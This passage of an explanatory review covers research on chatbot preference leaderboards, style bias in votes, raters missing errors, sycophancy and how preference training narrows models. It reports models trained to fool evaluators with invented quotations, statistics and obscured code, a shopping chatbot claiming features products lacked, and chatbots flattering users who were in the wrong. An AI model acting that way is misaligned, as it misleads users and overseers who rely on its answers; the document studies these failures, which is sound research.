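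The formatting adjustment slightly raised the correlation between Compar:IA's ranking and Arena's style-controlled ranking, from 0.768 to 0.808, though this change could be due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side so that readers can see how much a model's rank depends on presentation.

### Why a regression cannot show that a feature causes a win

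Bold text may be linked to winning because voters like it whatever the answer contains, in which case style control removes a bias. Or models that write better answers may also organise them better, in which case style control removes credit for part of what makes the answers good. On Compar:IA, models that used more formatting did tend to have higher scores, with a correlation of 0.60, but both explanations predict this.

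A simple example shows how a feature with no effect on voters can still predict their votes. Suppose voters care only about whether an answer is complete. Of the long answers, 80% are complete, compared with 40% of the short ones. Voters always choose a complete answer over an incomplete one, and otherwise toss a coin. When a long answer meets a short one:

- in 48% of cases (0.8 × 0.6), only the long answer is complete, and it wins
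- in 8% of cases (0.2 × 0.4), only the short answer is complete, and it wins
- in the other 44%, both are complete or both are incomplete, and each wins half the time.

The long answer wins 70% of the time (48% + 22%), although no voter cares about length. A regression of votes on length would give length a large positive weight. Style control would therefore lower the score of a model that wrote long answers because they were complete, even though padding would gain a model nothing with these voters.

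Giving each model its own score does not solve the problem. A model may write longer answers about subjects it knows well, so length can reflect completeness even among answers from the same model. Researchers can measure completeness and add it to the regression, but there may always be another quality they did not measure. The alternative is an experiment that changes an answer's length or formatting but not its content.

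### Hedging, tone and measured intelligence

Researchers can narrow the uncertainty by measuring whether the answers were right. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) did this for 128,317 English votes on Arena from mid-2024 and mid-2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The paper's regression included these accuracy scores, 13 style features and a separate score for each of 105 models, and it allowed voters to differ in how much they valued each feature.

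Accuracy had the largest effect. If two answers were otherwise alike, a voter with average tastes would choose one scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 about 73% of the time. Accuracy mattered less near the top of the scale, where a perfect answer would beat one scored 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer, or roughly three times as long in this data, would win 60% of the time. By these estimates, a perfect answer would roughly tie with one that scored 6 but was three times as long.

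Hedging slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning. Another language model labelled hedging as either assertive or tentative. Tentative hedging lowered the chance from 50% to about 47.5%, and assertive hedging lowered it to about 49%. For the average voter, tentative hedging reduced that chance nearly as much as a drop in accuracy from 10 to 9. This fits Prolific's finding that answers with better-calibrated confidence did slightly worse.

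Voters may disagree about hedging, though. The estimated differences between voters are larger than the average effect, and they imply that about 37% of voters prefer an answer with tentative hedging. The regression also does not separate hedging in correct answers from hedging in wrong ones. Hedging is most useful when the answer is wrong, so a model that hedges only when it is likely to be wrong might lose less than the average effect suggests, or even gain.

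Tone had almost no effect. A positive tone raised the chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, and a negative tone had no detectable effect. Arena's win rate for very positive answers over neutral ones was much higher, at 64%. Much of that advantage may have come from differences in which models wrote the answers, or in the answers' length and accuracy. The two studies also labelled tone differently, so they may not have measured quite the same thing.

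Fradkin and colleagues then tested how well benchmark results predict a model's score, using an index that combines seven tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Each ten points on the index went with a score about 43 points higher on Arena's scale, or about 19 points higher when the regression controlled for accuracy and style. Models that do better on benchmarks therefore seem to win partly by giving more accurate and better-presented answers. Because the regression added accuracy and style at the same time, it does not show how much of their lead comes from style alone.

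The accuracy scores also have errors. When a second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded a sample, the two models agreed 81% of the time on whether an answer's accuracy was low, medium or high. The estimate that 16% of voters place no weight on accuracy may partly reflect these errors. It also depends on the assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Without that assumption, the data fit equally well if 10% of voters mildly prefer less accurate answers.

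Voters disagree more about presentation. The average voter slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% prefer one without. About 46% dislike emoji, while only 9% prefer shorter answers.

In a simulation, Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a plain-language description of each user's tastes, such as a liking for concise answers or tables. Their preference model predicted that users would choose the personalised answer over an ordinary one 68% of the time. Nearly all of the gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, and very little from accuracy. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, and the preference model counts a link whether or not it works. No real users voted on these answers, so the result mainly shows that a system can raise its predicted approval without becoming more accurate.

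All of these studies can test only the features that someone thought to measure. Other methods find features automatically. *What's in my human feedback?* by Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson (2025) presents a way to learn interpretable descriptions from preference data. *From Weights to Words* (2026) takes up the related task of putting what a preference model has inferred into ordinary language that people can edit. Automatic methods may find features that researchers would never have listed. But answers with a feature found this way may still win because of something else that goes with it, as with length in the example above.

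### Pairwise rankings that match accuracy

Style can influence many votes without much changing the models' ranking. Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Correct Looks Better* on five benchmarks where every question had a known answer, covering difficult exam questions, graduate science, short factual questions, school mathematics and a mixture of reasoning tasks.

They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. They then showed pairs of answers to a language model, gpt-oss-20b, without telling it the correct answer, and asked which one it was more confident was right. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to its choices and compared the resulting ranking with a ranking by actual accuracy.

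On four of the benchmarks, the rank correlation was above 0.9. For the 12 models tested on the difficult exam questions, the two rankings disagreed about the order of only 4 of the 66 pairs. On the fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, they disagreed on about a fifth of pairs. The judge itself answered only 4.9% of these questions correctly. Asking it to mark each answer as correct or incorrect produced a worse ranking, with 38% of pairs in the wrong order.

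A poor judge can produce a good ranking because many of its mistakes cancel out. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and model B 50%, and the two succeed independently. Only A is right on 30% of questions, and only B on 20%. If the judge picks the correct answer 60% of the time when only one model is right, and guesses otherwise, A wins (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 51% of comparisons. With enough comparisons, A will reliably rank first despite this small lead. But a bias that favours particular models regardless of their accuracy can change the order.

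Remeli and Hardt looked for two such biases. They used style control to adjust for length and formatting, and added a term for answers from the judge's own model family. Neither correction changed the rankings much, even though in 58% of the pairs both answers were correct or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some basis other than correctness.

The more accurate model tended to win even in those pairs. One reason was what the researchers call echo, in which a model continues after its final answer, repeating itself or inventing new questions. They tested this by adding repeated text to answers on the reasoning benchmark, this time with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. When the two answers were equally correct, the judge chose the first answer 65% of the time. Adding echo to that answer cut this to 29%, and adding it to the other answer raised it to 81%. When only one answer was correct,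 echo had no clear effect.

Echo is a feature of presentation, but it helps the ranking here because models that repeat themselves also tend to be less accurate. It probably helps most in separating weak models from strong ones. Remeli and Hardt's detector flagged 98% of answers from Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model, and none from GPT-4o. Echo cannot separate two leading models if neither repeats itself. It could also stop helping if developers fixed the repetition without making their models more accurate, and Remeli and Hardt did not test models trained to win comparisons.

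These results are a serious argument against dismissing pairwise rankings as style contests, but they are less informative about Arena. The judges were language models asked about correctness, whereas Arena's visitors choose whichever answer they prefer, often to questions with no single correct answer. There is also some reason to doubt language-model judges, since *Style Outweighs Substance* found that their preferences in tests of alignment did not correlate with more concrete measures.

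Human votes also provide some support for this defence. Accuracy had the largest effect in Fradkin and colleagues' analysis of Arena. Compar:IA's raw ranking correlated with graduate science scores at 0.75, which is substantial but well below 0.9.

### Matching accuracy and missing something else

A close match with accuracy limits how much a ranking can show about anything unrelated to accuracy. If a model's preference score correlates with accuracy at r, its correlation with a quality that is unrelated to accuracy can be at most

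√(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.9, accuracy explains 81% of the variation in scores. Qualities unrelated to accuracy can explain at most the other 19%, so none of them can have a correlation above 0.44 with the score. If willingness to admit mistakes were unrelated to accuracy, a ranking that matched accuracy perfectly would contain no information about that willingness.

On SimpleQA, for example, models can decline to answer, and the Claude models did so 36% to 62% of the time. Remeli and Hardt measured accuracy as the share of attempted questions that a model got right. Suppose one model attempts 50 questions out of 100 and gets 30 right, while another attempts all 100 and gets 60 right. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first gives 20 wrong answers and the second gives 40. A ranking that matched this measure perfectly would rank them equally, even though someone who needed to avoid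 false information would have good reason to prefer the first.

The researchers also removed every pair in which a model had declined to answer, so their result does not show whether the judge would prefer an admission of ignorance to a confident mistake. Another of their tests suggests it might not. When they asked another small model, Phi-4, to grade answers one at a time, it marked 77% of the declined questions as incorrect, although its instructions included a separate label for them. This lowered the standing of models that had been more careful about what they knew.

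## Experiments on what raters notice

A vote does not show whether the voter missed an error or noticed it and didn't mind. Researchers can investigate this by showing people answers with known faults. In such experiments, people miss many factual errors, especially in confidently worded answers, and often prefer advice that takes their side.

### Factual errors in confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to ask for answers that sounded assertive, cautious, complex or simple, and collected a fifth set with no instruction about style. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 answers for seven kinds of error. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves for each kind.

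| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In the cautious answers, crowdworkers reported more than half as many factual errors as the researchers did, but in the assertive answers they reported less than a tenth as many. Complexity made little difference to how many errors crowdworkers reported.

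The researchers' own figures are imprecise. If they divided their 300 answers evenly, each style had about 60, and each figure rests on roughly 6 to 15 errors. They also knew what they were testing. But the crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found about twice as many as in the cautious ones. So a real difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain the pattern.

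Crowdworkers were asked to check each pair of answers for seven kinds of error and to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60p per pair, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes, a short time for so much checking.

Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5. They rated assertive answers slightly higher than ordinary ones and cautious answers lowest of all. Some of the penalty for caution may reflect refusals, since the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. (The error rates in the table exclude refusals.)

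In a separate experiment on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's text lowered it much less. People may still value accuracy, since factual errors take work to find and refusals are obvious.

The same experiment is a fairly direct test of the halo effect. The researchers sometimes swapped in an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. One obvious fault seems to have lowered their opinion of qualities it did not affect.

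### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. Crowdworkers checking facts quickly may not be trying very hard, so the researchers gave experienced evaluators more time and paid them more for correct judgements.

The study used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the passage in front of them and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves.

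The researchers compared each model before and after preference training. For the reading task, they trained one version with a reward model based on Arena votes and another with a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators also tended to rely on a few simple tests.

True accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases, but evaluators' approval of the models' answers rose by 9.4 percentage points with the Arena reward model, 6.0 with the other reading model and 14.3 in programming. The table shows how often evaluators were wrong overall and how often they accepted a wrong answer (the false-positive rate).

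| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | False-positive rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model based on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators in the second row had an error rate of 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They did not appear to be trying less hard. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

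After training, the reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. In one case, a model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations and statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

The trained programming model wrote harder-to-read code, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and its faulty programs could pass all of those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and it was laid out clearly enough for evaluators to find the mistake.

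### How realistic the training was

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found that it cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Training under these conditions can teach a model little except how to be persuasive.

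Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, this time with full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen's team replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time cannot check a long article either. They also said that common training software shortens texts this way, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. But their paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice.

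The critique greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary preference training produces misleading models. It does not affect the evidence that evaluators accepted more wrong answers when the arguments were better, however the models had learned to write them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether their more accurate model's mistakes would also be harder to spot.

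### Ratings before and after the outcome

Some faults in an answer show only after the user acts on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with 200 people and a shopping chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and saw a list of products whose features were hidden. They could ask the chatbot about features and prices before deciding whether to buy, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

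Half of the participants used a model trained on judgements made at the end of the conversation. The rest used one trained on judgements made after a simulated outcome, such as discovering that the television was not 8K. A larger language model supplied the judgements in both cases.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
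| Rating once buyers knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

A ranking based on the first ratings would put the two chatbots almost level, although one of them led far more people to buy something they didn't want. The model trained on immediate judgements tended to exaggerate the products' good points and sometimes claimed features they didn't have. Its first ratings had no detectable correlation with how well people's purchases met their needs, whereas the other model's first ratings did correlate with this.

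This experiment is close to a worst case for immediate ratings. The chatbot was the only source of information about the products, whereas a real shopper can read the specifications. The participants also lost no money if they chose badly, and the chatbots ran on a small model, Llama 3 8B. Still, many people use chatbots because they can't easily check the answer themselves, and they too have to rate the conversation before they know how things turned out.

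### Experts, laypeople and unlimited time

Experts might catch mistakes that other people miss, but there is little recent evidence from direct comparisons. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The laypeople gave all the models similar, favourable ratings.

The laypeople's preferences did not consistently match medical quality. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they tended to trust Gemini's answers more when the physicians rated them more accurate. With so few raters, these patterns may not hold in a larger study.

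The results can be consistent with the finding from Arena's founders that its voters agreed well with experts. A layperson can often recognise the better answer when the other one is vague or off topic, but choosing between two clear answers is much harder when one recommends the wrong dose. Two groups of raters can therefore agree on most pairs but disagree on the few where a mistake would be dangerous.

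More time helps when a question has a right answer. At 250 words a minute, reading one of Wen's passages would take about 15 minutes, but the evaluators had only three minutes. The answer key for the questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

Giving raters more time may not make them agree on open-ended questions. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) asked four committed students to compare answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for help. They separately judged each answer's thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style.

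The students' agreement averaged about 0.06 and never exceeded 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was low even when they compared GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues write that such votes may show that two models are about equally good at a task, so they do not dismiss them as noise. They also note that raters who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which model is better overall, which is a point in favour of leaderboards.

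### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is harder to classify than a factual error, because people may notice it and like it. The most detailed experiments are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 language models endorse users' actions. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that each of these writers was, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

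They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own past and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

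Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the average was for people who received the supportive replies.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply (regression estimate) | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

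Willingness to repair the relationship covered apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In messages to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

People who discussed their own conflicts with the supportive chatbot trusted it 8% to 9% more than others trusted the critical one, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. By a rough calculation from the quality ratings, if one user of each chatbot were picked at random, the supportive chatbot would get the higher rating about 59% of the time. If votes followed the same pattern, it would lead by more than 60 points on Arena's scale.

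Tone did not explain the effect on people's judgement. Making the reply warm and informal instead of machine-like did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

The main weakness is that the experiments compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that condemned the user, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. People may have disliked the critical chatbot for being harsh. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as support.

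### A choice between three chatbots

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabeled chatbots in random order and chose the one they would most like to continue with. One chatbot was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral, offering several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. People chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

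A separate study of 391 people found much the same. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more cared for and validated than those who talked to the neutral one, but they did not rate its practical advice and new perspectives as significantly better. At least some people can therefore tell good advice from pleasant conversation, and choose the pleasant conversation.

In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those assigned to talk with a sycophantic chatbot every other day continued to rate their conversations as more helpful than people with a neutral chatbot did, and they felt increasingly understood. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

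Part of the harm that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the critical chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. However, the two experiments did not measure quite the same things.

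### Which failures can be reduced

Raters miss errors and misplace their trust in a product recommendation largely because they lack time or knowledge. In Liang's experiment, people lowered their ratings once they learned that the television lacked the feature they had asked for. Where a program can simulate or check the outcome, a leaderboard could show it to voters before they choose.

Asking people to look for errors may also help. Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings were more closely related to almost every kind of error among people who had first worked through a list of possible errors than among people who had not. A leaderboard could easily try this, although voters would probably give extra weight to the errors on the list.

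The crowdworkers who could use Google and Wikipedia showed that access to a search engine is not enough. A tool that checks facts for people would save them effort but could introduce its own mistakes. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and others in which people relied too heavily on convincing but wrong explanations from language models.

People's liking for sycophantic advice looks more like a settled preference. It lasted three weeks, and the reasons they gave for it had little to do with the quality of the advice.

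But part of the preference may rest on a misunderstanding. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the chatbot as objective or fair, at about the same rate whether it was supportive or critical. Someone who wants an honest opinion and thinks they have received one might change their rating after learning that the chatbot would have supported almost anything they had done. Participants in these experiments were never told this and then asked to rate the chatbot again.

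### Paid raters and users with their own stakes

Defenders of preference rankings can reply that most of these experiments paid participants to work on assigned tasks, while Arena's visitors ask their own questions. A programmer who needs a script will run it, and someone asking about their own job knows more about it than a crowdworker does. Such users might catch many of the errors that paid raters missed.

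This is a good reason not to apply these studies' error rates directly to Arena. An experiment could settle the matter by having the people who asked the questions and a group of paid raters judge the same answers, some with known errors. None of the studies here did that.

Arena's visitors may also be less careful than Wen's evaluators, who earned more for being right. Visitors get free access to the models whether or not they think about their votes. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many visitors vote carelessly. When they replaced 10% of the votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones, two of the three models they tracked moved five places.

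Having a personal stake does not seem to protect people from flattery. Participants in Cheng's third experiment discussed their own conflicts and still rated the supportive chatbot higher. The gap in ratings was somewhat smaller than with imagined disputes, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the personal stake. Ibrahim's participants also discussed their own problems.

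Some users come to recognise sycophancy over time. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who complained that it failed to challenge them when they behaved badly, and who worried that constant validation was isolating people from their friends. Others valued the validation as emotional support and said it had helped them. Users with a real stake in the answer may well discover the problem when their code fails or a friend stops calling, but Arena users vote before such consequences appear.

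## Training experiments on preference and persona

Arena voters slightly dislike tentative hedging, so a model that always hedged would score only about 17 points lower on the leaderboard. Training can turn a preference this mild into a much stronger tendency in the model.

### How training magnifies a slight preference

In preference training, developers usually weigh higher reward against the penalty for moving away from the original model by maximising

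average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and is zero if nothing has changed. The number β (beta) sets the cost of moving. The best possible solution is

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and exp(x) is e to the power x. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof of this standard result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that skips the separate reward model, rests on the same formula.

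Suppose that before training, a model answers warmly half the time and plainly the other half, and people prefer the warm answer in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the warm answer's reward is higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a warm answer by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, and the share of warm answers rises to 88%. If β is 0.05, the odds rise about 55-fold and the share reaches 98%.

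With β at 0.1, raising the share of warm answers from 50% to 88% increases average reward by about 0.08 and adds a penalty of about 0.03. Raising it to 100% would increase reward by 0.10 but add a penalty of 0.07, so the net gain would be smaller. The table shows the final share of warm answers for different starting points.

| Share of warm answers at the start | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
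| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |

A model that starts out balanced ends up matching the votes only if β is 1. With no penalty, the best solution is to be warm every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that, in reinforcement learning generally, maximising average reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome and the penalty only pushes against it.

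The example assumes that the reward model learns the 55–45 split exactly, that training reaches the best solution, and that people care about no other difference between the two registers. Real training usually stops short of the best solution, and a reward model can exaggerate or miss a preference.

It also assumes that people's preference is the same for every prompt. Suppose they prefer the warm register 80% of the time for personal advice and 30% of the time for programming, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. The overall split is still 55–45. But if the reward model learns the difference, a model trained with β at 0.1 will almost always be warm when giving advice and almost never when writing code. Slight preferences produce a single register only if they favor the same register across most prompts, or if the reward model doesn't learn that they differ.

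### A taste for typical text

A preference for the familiar might well apply to most prompts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it with psychological findings that people tend to like text that is easy to process. They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under a base model, which has learned to predict ordinary text but has not been further trained as a chatbot.

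Their model of the reward is

reward = true usefulness + α × log(base probability)

where α (alpha) is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the trained model, with the base model as the starting point, gives

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the second term is the same for all of them and only γ matters. Suppose a base model tells one joke about coffee 40% of the time and three others 20% each. With γ at 3, the first joke's share rises to 73%, and with γ at 5 it rises to 91%, even though nobody thinks it is the funniest.

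To test whether raters favor typical answers, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer in each pair more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

But a more predictable answer may be better than an equally correct one in other ways, for example by being clearer or better organised, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. So the estimate probably includes some reasonable preferences along with any taste for the familiar. It also can't be used directly in the formula to predict how much variety a model will lose, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, while the formula uses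 the probability of the whole answer.

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges. This could strengthen the effect if training also made those models prefer predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found little sign of this. Further training made a model's own writing more predictable but barely changed its preferences when it judged other writing.

### When models lose variety

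An early experiment by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, comes fairly close to isolating preference training. They first trained LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. They then applied preference training to a copy of this model, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and setting β at 0.05.

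Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The copy with preference training produced summaries of the same post that varied much less in both wording and meaning. GPT-4 also rated its summaries as better, even for news articles, which neither model had been trained to summarize.

A uniform manner should also make answers to different prompts more alike. Kirk and colleagues found some evidence of this in summaries of different posts, but the difference between the two models was much smaller. They found no meaningful difference in variety on general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

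Two of their results don't fit a simple account based on the formula. Using the same reward model to choose the best of 16 ordinary summaries did not make summaries of different posts more alike in wording or meaning, so the reward model's scoring alone cannot explain that loss. Raising β, which should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, further reduced the variety of summaries of the same post. The formula describes the best possible solution, but training can evidently reach a different one.

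More recent studies measure variety after each stage of training. Zhang and colleagues measured it in poems by Tülu 3 70B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured it on 15 tasks for Olmo 3, another open model, which has an Instruct version and a Think version that reasons at length before answering. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed.

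| Model | Lost in supervised fine-tuning | Lost in preference training (DPO) | Left after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 38% | 23% | 39% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 62% | 4% | 34% |

In all three cases, learning from examples removed more variety than preference training did. Think probably lost more at that stage because its examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Preference training then had less variety left to remove. Instruct was not an independent test, because its supervised fine-tuning started from the narrowed Think model and restored some of the lost variety.

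The order can differ in other models. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model less or more varied than the text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the data.

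Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it doesn't hurt users. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated their comparison using only correct answers, 38% of the loss in variety remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions.

The trade-off is plainer for stories, which have no correct answers. Think and Instruct both lost 63% of the base model's variety, but a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Versions that skipped both supervised fine-tuning and DPO kept nearly all of the variety, but their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. People who want one good story will prefer the narrower models, though a teacher who asks for 30 different stories may not.

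### Similarity between different models

These experiments show repetition within a single model. If different developers train on the same tastes, their models might also become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported two main clusters of answers, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver, and warned of a long-term threat to human creativity.

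Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, and the rest included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles. In a set of answers from the original study, covering 43 models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. The answers were concentrated on one dominant idea, with a long tail of others, rather than in two clusters. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

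Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues treated answers as converging if their similarity exceeded a threshold such as 0.8, and compared them with answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt still exceeded 0.8 when the answers expressed different ideas. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after this stricter comparison.

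Neither study collected answers from people. Many people would probably also compare time to a river, so we don't know whether the models are more alike than human writers would be. Both studies also examined finished models, so they can't show what made the models similar. The models learned from overlapping web text, and many then learned from answers written by other models.

Fiction offers a clearer case of imitation. Many models reuse the same names and settings, such as a lighthouse and a man called Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The model could have learned the pattern by copying those stories, without anyone preferring it. The stock names also vary between models, with Elara typical of Google's Gemma, so models can be repetitive in different ways.

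### Agreement with the user

Researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training more often than any other behaviour. Much of the argument for this link comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), which analysed comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic. The researchers described the answers by a set of features and used a regression to estimate which features predicted the crowdworkers' choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Other things being equal, the crowdworkers favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs.

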